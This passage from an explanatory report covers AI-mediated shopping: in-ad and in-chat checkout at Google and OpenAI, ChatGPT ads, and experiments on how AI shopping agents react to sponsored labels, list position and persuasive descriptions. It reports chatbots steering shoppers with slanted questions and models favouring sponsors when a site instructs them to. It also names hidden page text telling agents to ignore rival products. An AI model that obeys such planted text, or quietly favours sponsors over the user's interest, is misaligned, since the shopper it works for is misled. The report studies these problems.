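The shoppers were also simulated. In the main test, each was a program with fixed preferences that compared the two features in the question and answered honestly. A real person might defeat the trick by replying that she mostly cares about sound, or she might not think to say so, especially if she had never bought headphones before. Li's experiment cannot show how often either would happen. It also used the same simple pattern of strengths for every product type. It shows that the method can work, but Li does not suggest that any real shopping platform uses it.

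Google's closest match is AI Mode, which can ask a shopper about her needs and then show her products from several sellers, some of them ads. Business Agent for Leads also asks questions, and Google's page for advertisers recommends using the conversation "to filter prospects". These questions are designed to serve the advertiser. A university's chatbot might ask whether a student prefers small classes or a lively campus, both of which the university offers, and never ask what she can afford. But the chatbot doesn't choose between universities for her, so she has more chance to notice what it left out.

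An outside auditor who checks only the recommendation could miss this kind of steering. Li had an AI judge review 20 of the slanted conversations, and it found every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, including five that suited her noticeably worse than the alternative. The judge caught the problem when asked to assess whether the question covered the strengths of both products. In the doubtful cases, asking a second, neutral question removed almost all of the harm.

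## Checkout inside ads and chats

Google's ads have traditionally sent shoppers to the retailer's website to pay. At Marketing Live, Google said that people would soon be able to pay inside some ads instead. Two months earlier, OpenAI had given up a similar checkout in ChatGPT.

### From ad to order

Google started with Shopping ads on YouTube. Retailers buy these through Demand Gen, a campaign type for video and picture ads on YouTube, Gmail and Google's Discover feed. Unlike someone searching for a product, a YouTube viewer hasn't asked to see one. If an ad shows her a backpack during a hiking video, and she has to open the shop's website and type in her address to buy it, she may go back to the video instead.

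With UCP checkout, she can buy the backpack without leaving YouTube. The retailer first connects its systems to UCP and adds the label "native_commerce" to the eligible products in its feed. Only those products get a "Buy" button, according to Google's help page for retailers. Once she presses it, the purchase works like native checkout from Universal Cart. Google Pay supplies her card and address, and the retailer takes the payment and ships the backpack.

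*Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Google demonstration in which an agent orders a $35 bouquet from a flower shop and adds the discount code 10OFF. The shop's system takes off $3.50 and returns a total of $31.50. The retailer therefore still controls the price, even though the shopper never visits its site.

Retailers can also shorten the path to purchase while still bringing shoppers to their own sites. Google's *YouTube Shopping Ads 2026 Best Practices* (2026) recommends checkout links, which take viewers from the ad straight to the retailer's checkout page. It says advertisers who add them get 11% more sales value on average, at a similar cost per sale or return on ad spend. Common Thread Collective's *Google's July 2026 Demand Gen Drop* (2026), an advertising agency's guide, cites a 6% average rise in the number of conversions.

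Google's guide gives no such figure for UCP checkout. Its evidence supports getting people to the shop's checkout faster, which is different from keeping them on YouTube.

In September, Google also invited US retailers to test Business Agent, its product chatbot, in YouTube ads. Viewers can ask it questions before buying, such as whether a laptop fits in the advertised backpack. The test covers only English-language ads that play during videos on phones, and payment needs a separate set-up, according to *Google讓YouTube廣告能問商品，台灣商家如何準備AI接單？* (林, 2026).

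### What had launched by December

By late July, payment inside YouTube ads was available to selected retailers in the US, according to Common Thread Collective. In November, Google offered it to advertisers, alongside checkout links, in *Win the holiday shopping season with November’s Demand Gen Drop* (2026). Google has not published how many ads carry the payment button.

Google had also promised to let shoppers pay in instalments through Affirm and Klarna. This could matter for ads, since someone who sees a $600 tent in a video may not have planned to spend that much that day. The Keyword, a trade news site, wrote in May that both options were "now embedded" in Google Pay, but Google's post from the same day described them as still to come.

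| Feature | Google's timing in May | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout in YouTube Shopping ads | "Soon" | Available to selected US retailers |
| Checkout in Direct Offers | "Soon" | No general launch confirmed |
| Affirm and Klarna for UCP purchases | No date | No launch confirmed |
| AI Mode checkout in Canada and Australia | "In the coming months" | Expansion to Canada reported in November; Australia added by 1 December |
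| AI Mode checkout in the UK | Later | Unclear |
| AI Mode checkout in India | Not mentioned | Added by 1 December |
| Hotel booking in AI Mode | "In the coming months" | No launch confirmed |
| Food delivery through Google Maps | "In the coming months" | No launch confirmed |

It is a little unclear where checkout is available outside the US. *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada* (Osmundson, 2026) reported the Canadian expansion in early November. But *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India* (Schwartz, 2026) found that Google's help page for shoppers now lists retailers in the US, Australia and India in one sentence and also includes Canada and the UK in another.

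Until May, UCP had operated mainly in US retail (PPC Land, 2026). Google planned to extend the checkout to hotels and food delivery, letting people book a room in AI Mode or order dinner from a conversation in Maps. Booking a hotel is more complicated than buying a backpack, since it involves dates, room types and cancellation terms. According to Google's *UCP is expanding to new industries, starting with Lodging and Food*, approved businesses with complex checkouts can use an "embedded" version, which might suit hotels better than the standard one.

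Google increased the number of participating shops by enrolling many of them automatically. In March, retailers had to fill in a form and wait. But on 22 September, Shopify merchants received emails saying that Google had matched their stores to its product data and enabled native checkout in AI Mode and Gemini. *Google switched on AI Mode checkout for Shopify stores without asking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that merchants who didn't want it had to switch it off themselves.

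Before that, participation looked low. A study published in May checked more than three million websites for the public file that UCP uses and found it on only 26. The real number of sellers was probably higher, because the scan found none of Google's launch partners, and Wayfair's "Buy" button was already live in Google's search results. After September, the number of shops with native checkout is a poor measure of how many wanted it.

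### OpenAI's Instant Checkout

OpenAI had tried to sell products in ChatGPT first, launching Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025, when more than 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) gives the example of a shopper who asks for gifts for a ceramics lover. ChatGPT shows her some products, and if one supports Instant Checkout, she can tap "Buy", confirm the delivery and payment details, and finish the purchase in the chat.

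ChatGPT's checkout was similar in design to Google's. ChatGPT passed the order to the retailer, which accepted or declined it, took the payment and shipped the goods. ChatGPT and the retailer exchanged the data through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard that OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe.

At first, people could buy only from US Etsy sellers, one item at a time. OpenAI said that more than a million Shopify merchants were "coming soon" and that it would let people buy several items at once.

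Retailers paid OpenAI a "small fee" on each completed purchase. OpenAI did not disclose the amount, but it refunded the fee if the customer returned the product, according to eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*.

OpenAI said that the fee did not affect ChatGPT's recommendations, which were "organic and unsponsored", and that products with Instant Checkout would get no preference. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT would consider whether each offered Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. A shop that paid OpenAI a fee could therefore appear above another selling the same vase at the same price. OpenAI said this was to improve the shopper's experience, and it may have been, but a company that earns a commission has a reason to favour the shops that pay it, even if it sells no ads.

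OpenAI removed the feature on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026). Almost three weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide". Retailers would use their own checkouts, and OpenAI would concentrate on helping people find products.

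OpenAI kept some of what it had built. TechInformed noticed that its documentation still listed Instant Checkout for approved partners. Target, Sephora, Best Buy and other retailers use the Agentic Commerce Protocol to send ChatGPT their product data. Shopify merchants complete their sales on their own websites, which open in a browser inside ChatGPT. Walmart built its own app within ChatGPT, where customers can link their Walmart accounts, use their loyalty benefits and pay Walmart directly.

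The research firm Forrester observed in *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* that sending people to retailers' websites makes ChatGPT a source of referrals, as search engines have always been.

### Did shoppers reject it?

OpenAI's explanation covers what retailers needed but not whether shoppers wanted to pay in a chat. AdExchanger attributed the withdrawal to a "lack of actual shopping within the chatbot". If people prefer to research products in a chat and buy elsewhere, Google's checkout may fail too. But perhaps few people bought anything because there was little to buy and the checkout worked badly. In that case, Google would have a better chance because it already has product data from a huge number of shops.

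Shoppers had little to buy. On 3 March, Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told an investor conference that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. OpenAI had promised that more than a million would do so.

OpenAI also never built a system to collect state sales taxes for the checkout, according to *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout*, from the trade blog EcomCrew. EcomCrew took this as a sign that sales were always small, but it could also have helped keep them small if it deterred retailers from joining. The Keyword reported that payment processing, tax and stock management had all slowed OpenAI down. ForkLog's *OpenAI Abandons Instant Checkout Feature in ChatGPT* quotes the view that the company "underestimated the complexity of implementing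 transactions".

A shortage of shops can explain why there were few sales in total, but not why someone who has found a product and can see a "Buy" button would not press it. The best evidence on that comes from Walmart, which had plenty of products. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that Walmart's head of AI, Daniel Danker, told WIRED that conversion rates were three times lower for purchases completed inside ChatGPT than when ChatGPT sent people to Walmart's website.

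A second figure supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) reported that fewer than 1% of people used the buy button, compared with an industry average of 3 to 4%. It is unclear who measured this, and the average presumably also includes regular customers who went to a shop intending to buy.

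Walmart's result counts against that particular checkout, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT users are unwilling to buy. The people Walmart compared had all started in ChatGPT, and those who went on to Walmart's website bought more often. They may have trusted the familiar site more, and they could do more there, such as add other groceries or use a saved card. The two groups may also have been looking at different products. Walmart called the original version of the checkout "rudimentary", according to Shopifreaks, and it has its own reasons to prefer a checkout it controls.

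Google can fix some of these problems. It has many shoppers' card details and addresses, its cart holds several products, and retailers can let customers link their loyalty accounts. The Keyword argued that UCP also avoids OpenAI's difficulties by leaving the purchase to the merchant's own system. But OpenAI had left payment and delivery to merchants too, so Google's real advantage is probably its existing connections with them. Finkelstein's dozen merchants in March included any who sold through Google's AI, so even those connections took time to become useful.

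By the 2026 holiday season, Google had enrolled Shopify stores automatically and people could save products in Universal Cart, so low sales would be harder to blame on a shortage of shops. But neither Google nor OpenAI appears to have published figures by early December on how many people bought inside their AI services that season.

*Etsy gains 36% in holiday sales, partly credited to Google AI Max* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google told retailers that 61% of shoppers used AI during the 2025 holidays and that 94% of those found it valuable. These figures don't show how many shoppers checked out inside an ad or chat, since the 61% could include someone who asked a chatbot for gift ideas and then bought the gift in a toy shop.

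Axios concluded in March that AI was mostly influencing what people decided to buy, not where they paid. The published evidence still supports that, although the companies that could best test it have not published their sales data.

### Ads in ChatGPT

As OpenAI withdrew from checkout, it moved into advertising. When it announced its plans for ads in January 2026, it said they would be labelled, kept separate from ChatGPT's answers, and not allowed to influence them. This separation is stricter than in Google's Highlighted Answers, where an ad can be an item on a recommended list.

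By September, ads appeared in 47% of ChatGPT conversations about video games and were becoming more common in conversations about shopping (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*). The data covered US desktop users, so the share could differ on phones.

That month OpenAI also began testing Sponsored Agents, which it describes in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A person who clicks an ad can talk to a chatbot sponsored by the business, much as she can with Google's Business Agent. Because she has to click first, ChatGPT's own answer stays separate from the sponsored conversation.

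OpenAI connected its ad tools to Shopify, so shops could use them from software they already had. Amazon, which had announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February, began selling ChatGPT ads to some US advertisers in a pilot (Adams, 2026, *Amazon pilots ad services in ChatGPT*). Delta Vacations was one of the first to try them.

*Amazon Ads gains a ChatGPT ad surface as Delta Vacations tests first* (Rijo, 2026) describes attribution as still unsettled. Someone might see a holiday ad in ChatGPT on Monday and book on the airline's website on Thursday. OpenAI can count the click, but it learns about the booking only if someone reports it back. A company that both shows the ad and runs the checkout has less of this problem.

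### What a confirmed sale is worth

When a viewer buys a backpack inside a YouTube ad, Google knows which ad she saw and that she ordered the backpack. With an ordinary ad, Google relies on code on the retailer's website to detect the order, and that code can miss it if she returns later on a different device.

Even a small number of confirmed orders could help Google learn which viewers are likely to buy, and show them more ads. Google's guide for YouTube advertisers already recommends AI targeting to find people who will use the quick checkout. The method has limits, because people who buy a backpack mid-video may be unusually impulsive, and a confirmed sale doesn't prove that the ad caused it.

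Knowing about the sale would also let Google charge a commission, as OpenAI did. Suppose a shop sells a $100 backpack and earns $40 on each one before advertising costs. It can pay $1 per click or a 20% commission per sale.

| Share of clicks that lead to a sale | Shop's ad cost per sale at $1 a click | Shop's ad cost per sale with commission | Google earns from 1,000 clicks at $1 each | Google earns from the same clicks with commission |
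|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $50 | $20 | $1,000 | $400 |
| 5% | $20 | $20 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 8% | $12.50 | $20 | $1,000 | $1,600 |

With click pricing, the shop takes the risk that few clicks lead to sales. If only 2% do, it loses $10 on every backpack it sells. A commission guarantees the shop $20 a sale, and Google loses money if people click without buying. Commissions could attract small shops that cannot afford a failed campaign.

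A commission would also change which products Google has a reason to promote. Google may earn no more from a click on a $200 backpack than from a click on a $100 one, but a 20% commission would be $40 instead of $20. Google would earn at least as much by recommending the expensive backpack if shoppers were at least half as likely to buy it. This would matter most in AI Mode, where Gemini also writes the advice.

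For now, Google may prefer charging for clicks to taking a commission on sales. Walmart's experience in ChatGPT suggests that having people pay inside an ad might cut the share who buy by two-thirds. If that share fell from 5% to about 1.7%, Google's commission from 1,000 clicks would fall from $1,000 to about $333. Charging per click would still bring in $1,000, at least until shops noticed the drop in sales and lowered their bids.

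Google has neither announced nor ruled out a commission on native checkout, in ads or elsewhere. The YouTube guide describes an arrangement in which a retailer uses a creator's video as an ad and pays the creator a commission only when the video leads to sales. The retailer still runs a Demand Gen campaign to show the video.

Google charged retailers a commission on an earlier checkout, Buy on Google. It dropped the commission in 2020 to attract more sellers and closed the checkout in 2023. Webster argues in *Google’s Next Big Bet Is a Business It’s Never Won* (2026) that Google now earns less from each AI search and is relying on a new business model to make up for it. If she is right, Google has more reason to try a commission again, but it would first have to show retailers that people buy things inside ads and chats.

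## How AI buyers respond to sponsored products

A payment button in an ad helps a seller only if someone notices the ad and wants the product. When an AI agent compares products and picks one, the ad has to influence the agent. The bookshop experiment showed that chatbots can persuade people to choose sponsored products, but the people in it still made the choice themselves.

Researchers have since tested AI shopping agents in simulated stores, with mixed results for companies that sell ads. The agents were less likely to pick a product with a sponsored label, but they tended to favour products in good positions, which are much of what advertisers pay for.

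### A store with eight products

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, first appeared in August 2025 and is one of the most detailed tests of how AI agents choose products. The researchers built a mock store called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator), where an agent saw eight products of the same kind, such as toothpastes, in two rows and chose one to buy.

Each product had a title, a price, a star rating and a review count. Some also had a "Sponsored" label, an "Overall Pick" label (the store's own recommendation) or a label warning that stock was low. The researchers shuffled the products' positions, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and assigned the labels at random.

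On a real site, a product marked "Overall Pick" is probably quite good, so nobody can tell whether it sells because of the label or the quality. ACES assigned labels at random, so bad products were as likely to get one as good ones, and if labelled products sold more, the label was the cause.

The main estimates cover Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, each of which made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices. The table shows how one change affects the chance that an agent picks a product it would otherwise pick 10% of the time. The rows for reviews and price are calculated from the study's coefficients.

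| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

The low-stock warning, which shops use to hurry people along, did nothing measurable for Claude or GPT-4.1 and put Gemini off slightly.

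All three models were somewhat less likely to choose a product labelled as sponsored. A seller could offset this by cutting the price by about 8% for Claude, 14% for GPT-4.1 and 11% for Gemini. The store's own recommendation had a much larger effect, especially on Gemini, which became more than four times as likely to choose the product. The models therefore responded in opposite ways to two kinds of message from the store, even though both were random and neither contained any information about quality.

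Position also had a large effect on what the models picked. All three favoured the top row, but within it GPT-4.1 favoured the left, Claude the centre and Gemini the right. Claude picked one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row.

### What an ad is worth when an agent shops

A sponsored placement has a label that makes agents less likely to pick the product and a position that makes them more likely to pick it. In a simple model of the combined effect, each product has a weight, and the chance that the agent picks it is that weight divided by the total. Four equal products have a weight of 1 each, so each gets 25% of the sales.

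Suppose one seller buys an ad, and the sponsored label multiplies its product's weight by 0.67. The product's share falls from 25% to 0.67 out of 3.67, or about 18%. If the ad also moves the product to a better position, which multiplies the weight by 1.65, its share becomes about 1.11 out of 4.11, or 27%, slightly more than without the ad.

Those two multipliers are invented, but ACES used the same kind of model, so its estimates can replace them. The study expressed the value of moving up a row as a price increase. With Claude and GPT-4.1, a product in the top row could cost roughly twice as much and sell as well as it did in the bottom row. With Gemini it could cost only 17% more. Converted into multipliers, and with the other three products left in the bottom row, the figures are roughly these:

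| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the sponsored label on weight | × 0.87 | × 0.78 | × 0.77 |
| Effect of moving to the top row | × 3.1 | × 3.1 | × 1.4 |
| Share with the label alone | 23% | 21% | 20% |
| Share with the label and the top row | 47% | 44% | 27% |
| Share with "Overall Pick" and no ad | 49% | 43% | 69% |

If 100 agents visit the store and the seller earns $20 a sale, the ad brings about 22 extra sales, worth $440, when the agents run on Claude, but one or two, worth $20 to $40, when they run on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An advertiser who pays the same price for both will overpay for one of them, and may not know which agents are visiting.

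The seller also depends on the store to give the labeled product a better position. If the ad appears in the same row as unpaid products, or lower down, the seller could be paying for an ad that reduces its sales.

### Lists without a page

Some agents will never see a web page because a retailer's system can send them product data directly, for example under UCP. The researchers therefore repeated the test with plain lists of data and no pictures. In one list, a $35.97 Boka toothpaste has its "sponsored" field set to true, and a $12.96 Colgate toothpaste has "overall_pick" set to true.

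The agents were still less likely to choose sponsored products and more likely to choose the store's picks. The order of the list also still affected their choices. Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item, and Gemini favoured the third.

Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. When the researchers also told them to prioritise price, the agents became much more sensitive to price and less influenced by "Overall Pick", though some of their preference for certain positions remained. A shopper can therefore weaken the store's influence by being clear about what she wants, as Maier and colleagues also found with sponsored flights.

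### Do newer models behave the same way?

All three models in those tables are out of date. Besbes and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview in a later poster, and the effects go in the same directions. The sponsored label reduces sales, the store's recommendation increases them, and the effect of position varies by model. Newer versions have since replaced those models too, so the exact percentages are now dated, though the sponsorship penalty persisted through one change of generation.

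The evidence on listing position is less settled. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions run with five AI models to data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more products than people do. Like people, they were less likely to open listings further down, but the drop was smaller. They were least likely to open listings in the middle, whereas people's interest fades towards the bottom.

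A listing's position affected the models' choices mainly when they were set to low reasoning effort, meaning they did little step-by-step working before answering. Wadi and Ma suggest that what a listing displays may matter more than where it appears.

This could explain some of the disagreement between studies, since an agent that reasons for longer has more chance to compare every product properly. It would also mean that the value of a sponsored placement depends partly on how much computing power the owner lets the agent use. Google answers a huge number of shopping questions for free, so it has a reason to keep the reasoning short.

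*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit from October, found a milder preference for the first option. Across 14,976 trials, agents chose it 56.3% of the time, and about 65% of the time when the products differed little otherwise. When agents saw product images, their choice depended almost entirely on order. Placement may therefore influence an agent that looks at pictures of products more easily than one that reads a list.

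Researchers at the MIT Media Lab tested 17 models in more than 80,000 experiments and also found that order, ratings, price and psychological nudges largely determined the models' choices. They describe the models as following simple rules that break easily. The tests generally show that presentation affects what agents buy, but their results differ on how much of that effect comes from position.

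### Each model is a different market

The researchers also shuffled the products' positions, without changing any other details, and counted how often each model bought each product. The models often bought a few products heavily and never bought some others. Their favourites also differed. According to Columbia Business School, Claude chose one brand of fitness watch nearly twice as often as the other models did.

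Human shoppers have different preferences, so a store with eight toothpastes can usually sell some of each, but a million people who use the same assistant may end up with the same one. If an update changes which brand the assistant prefers, sales could shift overnight. In an experiment, replacing one version of Gemini with a newer one changed market shares in several product categories, although the listings were identical.

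For a seller, a drop in sales caused by an update is more like losing a large wholesale customer than like a change in public taste. An advertiser could respond by bidding more for placement, but it would first have to notice that the update had caused the drop.

Sellers can also rewrite their listings. In another experiment, the researchers randomly chose one product in each category from those that had made some sales. They gave an AI model a picture of the page, the product's features and every product's market share, and asked it to write a better description without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. The agents then shopped again, 200 times per category, with everything else unchanged.

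With its new description, the product gained an average of 2.7 percentage points of market share with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. The description made no statistically significant difference in three-quarters of the combinations of product and model, but the gains in the rest were often large. A mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, toilet paper 15.4 with Claude, and a phone case 23.6 with Gemini.

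Only one seller rewrote its listing each time. If all eight did so, some of these gains would presumably cancel out. But a rewrite costs almost nothing, so sellers have little reason not to try, and they may lose sales to competitors if they don't.

### What a seller can change

Price cuts were a weak tool for sellers in ACES. Suppose a product sells for $100 and costs the seller $70. If ten out of 100 agents buy it, the seller makes a profit of $300. A 10% discount would raise the number of buyers to about 12 but cut the profit on each sale from $30 to $20, so total profit would fall to about $240. The discount would raise profit only if the seller had a much higher margin or if shoppers had told their agents to look for the lowest price.

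Better ratings did far more. With Claude, an extra tenth of a star helped a product as much as cutting its price by about a quarter. Sellers can earn higher ratings by improving the product, which takes time, or buy fake ratings, which is fraud. The fraud is more tempting when agents give so much weight to small differences in ratings.

Product data is cheaper to improve. In January, when it announced UCP, Google also said it would add dozens of new fields, called conversational attributes, to the product feed. Retailers can use them to answer common questions about a product and to list compatible accessories or substitutes. For example, a lamp's listing could state which bulbs it takes and whether it dims. If the seller leaves out that the lamp dims, AI Mode may not mention it to someone who asks for a dimmable bedside lamp.

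The rewritten descriptions in ACES suggest that such details could affect sales, although the study did not test Google's new fields and most of the rewrites had no effect. A retailer with thousands of products would do better to start with the fields that answer questions customers already ask than to fill in every field for every product.

The "Overall Pick" label had the most influence in the ACES store, and sellers cannot buy it directly. If sellers could, the label would be an ad, and an honest store would have to mark it as sponsored. An agent relies on the label because it is not an ad, so advertisers would value it highly if the store sold it secretly. This gives the store an unhealthy incentive to do so, perhaps indirectly, for example by making it easier for big advertisers to qualify.

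The AI explainers in Google's ads raise a similar problem. A shopping agent that read one of those ads might discount the "Sponsored" label and treat the explainer as a trustworthy recommendation from Google. Nobody appears to have tested how agents respond to the label and the explainer together.

### Where description ends and manipulation begins

Adding a mousepad's dimensions to its listing helps a shopping agent do its job, and most people would call that description. Most would call it manipulation if the seller hid a sentence on the page telling agents to ignore every other mousepad, which is an attempt to stop the agent from doing its job. Cases between these two are harder to classify.

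A reasonable test for a change to a product page is whether it would also help a shopper who read the page herself. Adding true facts about the product passes, as does putting the most important fact first. Hidden text fails because its author did not intend the shopper to see it, and made-up awards fail because they would mislead her as well as the AI buyer.

A seller may also include wording that is true but useless, only because a particular model responds to it. *A Cue's Hidden Price* measures this effect as a "price equivalent", the extra amount an agent will pay for a product because of persuasive text. In its headphone test, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, almost always picked the cheaper pair when two pairs differed only in price. But it would pay 19.8% more for a pair whose description appealed to authority. A claim of scarcity raised that amount by only 1.6%, slightly less than a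 neutral sentence did.

An appeal to authority could let the seller of a $100 pair of headphones charge almost $20 more without losing the sale. The shopper might be happy to pay some of that if a respected reviewer really did recommend the headphones. But if the wording only sounds authoritative, she pays the extra for nothing, without ever having seen the wording.

The ACES rule against invented features would exclude the worst cases but not this one. The study also can't show whether the new descriptions helped agents choose better or just pushed them towards another product, because it had no shoppers for whom researchers could judge which mousepad was best.

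*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes a simulation in which a platform adjusts its rankings and sellers adjust their listings, each by trial and error. The AI agents doing the buying have biases, such as a preference for the first product. Sellers who bid more appear first, agents choose them more often, and the platform's software learns to favor this arrangement because it earns money. Both sides end up exploiting the agents' biases without intending or agreeing to, and without the platform knowing why its rankings work. The simulation shows how this could happen in a real store, but not that it has.

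### A market where the agent makes no mistakes

The experiments put imperfect agents in a store with fixed competitors. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) instead presents a mathematical model in which the AI judges products perfectly and the sellers change their prices in response.

Three firms sell one product each: A is the best, B is in the middle and C is the worst. The platform hosts two of them and earns a commission when they sell. Another site sells the third. Without AI, shoppers compare only the two that the platform hosts. The AI can reach all three and knows how much each shopper is willing to pay for quality. It works in one of two ways:

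- **Assistance:** the AI shows the shopper the two best products for her, and she chooses.
- **Delegation:** the AI picks the best one, and she only approves the purchase.

In this model, the people make the mistakes. When they compare two products, they pay too much attention to whichever difference stands out, price or quality. A shopper can therefore make a worse choice after the AI gives her perfectly accurate advice.

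In an illustration with numbers that are not from the paper, a shopper would value coffee machine A at $200, B at $160 and C at $100. At first she sees only A for $120 and C for $70. She values A so much more than C that she buys it despite the higher price, and comes out $80 ahead. Then the platform adds an AI assistant. Competition lowers the price of A to $115, and the assistant recommends both A and B, with B priced at $85.

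A is still her best choice, since it is worth $40 more to her than B and costs only $30 more. But the two machines are now fairly similar, so the difference in price stands out. If she gives the difference in quality only 70% of its proper weight, she values it at $28 and buys B. She comes out $75 ahead instead of $80, even though her old favourite got cheaper and the assistant ranked everything correctly. Guo and colleagues call this the "alignment paradox". Consumers as a group can gain even when some of them lose.

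In their results, the assistant's effect on prices depends on which products the platform hosts. It lowers both prices when the platform hosts A and C, but can raise them when the platform hosts A and B, even though showing shoppers more products might be expected to lower prices.

This is because B has to charge everyone the same price. Suppose 60 wealthier shoppers would pay $100 for B, and cutting the price to $70 would attract another 20. B would take in $6,000 at the higher price but only $5,600 at the lower one. It therefore keeps its price at $100 and gives up the other 20 shoppers, even though the assistant may be recommending it to them.

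For B, appearing in front of one of the 60 shoppers is therefore worth up to $100, while appearing in front of one of the 20 is worth nothing. The model includes commissions but no payments for ads, so it does not predict the price of a sponsored placement. But it suggests that a seller should care who sees its product and which rival appears next to it. A seller that pays for AI recommendations by the thousand would be paying for many that are worth nothing to it.

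Shoppers who delegate a purchase don't compare products themselves, so advertisers can't compete for their attention. An ideal agent would pick the best product wherever it appeared, and a better position would be worth nothing. Sponsored positions are valuable because agents, like those in ACES, fall short of this ideal. That value should shrink if agents become better shoppers, as Wadi and Ma's results on reasoning effort hint they might.

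In the model, the platform does at least as well with delegation as with assistance. But it may still earn less than it did before AI, because the agent sends some shoppers to the outside seller, whose sales bring no commission. The platform would then have a reason to make its agent slightly imperfect.

### Whose agent is it?

Nobody told the agents in ACES to favour the store's sponsors, and sponsorship counted against a product. In the flight experiments by Wu and colleagues, the booking site's instructions encouraged the assistant to favour sponsors, and most models usually did. The two studies used different models and products, so they cannot prove that the results differed because of who the agent worked for.

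A second paper by Wadi and Ma, *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026), addresses the question more directly by varying the party for whom a shopping agent works, according to Li's summary. Its subtitle, "Role Assignment Induces Sponsorship Bias in LLM Recommenders", gives the conclusion that the role assigned to a model can by itself tilt its recommendations towards sponsors.

If that holds for commercial products, the label on the ad matters less than who wrote the agent's instructions. Sally Hubbard's similarly titled report for the Open Markets Institute, *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, argues that policymakers should make sure either that agents work for their users or that users know when an agent works for a company. Informing users is easier to enforce, but the bookshop experiments with labels give some reason to doubt that it is enough.

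Google has a conflict of interest because it both sells the ads and runs the shopper's agent. An outside agent doesn't have this conflict with the store it visits, though it may have others. Stores can respond by blocking it.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon earns money from sponsored listings. According to Envisioning, which tracks technology trends, Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity in November 2025 over agents in its Comet browser that were shopping through customers' Amazon accounts, while promoting its own AI tools, Rufus and Buy for Me.

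Amazon argues that an outside agent should identify itself and accept a store's decision on whether to allow it. It accuses Perplexity of disguising Comet as an ordinary Chrome browser. It also says automated visits cause trouble for its advertising business because it has to detect them and avoid charging advertisers for them.

Perplexity replies that Comet acts for the customer, with her login and permission, and should be able to go wherever she can. The company has accused Amazon of caring more about ads and sponsored results than about making shopping easier.

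In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of customers' Amazon accounts. The judge thought Amazon would probably succeed in arguing that Comet needed Amazon's permission even if the customer had given theirs. An appeals court then put the order on hold.

Advertisers pay to reach people, and they would be right to complain if they were billed when software viewed their listing and penalized it. But Perplexity is right that Amazon benefits when customers have to look at sponsored products themselves. The ACES results suggest that Amazon would keep a good deal of influence over visiting agents, since it would still decide how products are ordered and which ones it recommends. It would have less influence over agents that reason carefully or have firm instructions about price.

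Amazon also sends its own agent into other companies' stores. Guo and colleagues note that its Shop Direct service lists more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, and that Buy for Me can purchase tens of millions of them. If stores have the right to turn agents away, those merchants can turn away Amazon's too. Such a rule is less of a risk to Google where it uses UCP, because those retailers have agreed to the connection. The risk is greater for Google's older agentic checkout, which visits the retailer's site to buy.

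## Measuring ads when the shopper never visits the store

Advertisers on Google judge an ad by the records from its first appearance to the sale. Agentic shopping removes one of these records, the visit to the store's site, when the shopper checks out on Google. It also adds records of agents comparing products, which look like a person's interest but may mean something else.

### What happens to each record

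Suppose two people buy the same $60 running shoes. The first clicks a search ad, looks at four pairs, reads the returns policy and comes back two days later to buy. The second asks AI Mode for shoes for wide feet, sees an ad in the answer and pays with Google Pay.

The shop earns the same from both, but it learns much less about the second. Aimerce, which sells software to online shops, told retailers that they were paying for the click without getting the visit.

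A third shopper might send an outside agent such as Meta's Muse, which runs its own browser, so the shop gets a visit from software rather than from the shopper.

| Record | Ordinary search ad | Ad in AI Mode, checkout at Google | Outside agent browses for the shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impression | The ad appeared on a page a person opened | The ad appeared in or near an answer | The ad may have loaded with no person watching |
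| Click | A person chose to open the shop's site | Google has not explained whether pressing "Buy" counts | The agent opened a link, perhaps one of many |
| Site visit | The shop records it | None | The shop records it, but the visitor is software |
| Browsing history | Pages the person looked at | The shop has none; Google has the conversation | Pages the agent opened |
| Last-click credit | Goes to the last ad the person clicked | There may be no click to credit | May go to an ad the shopper never saw |

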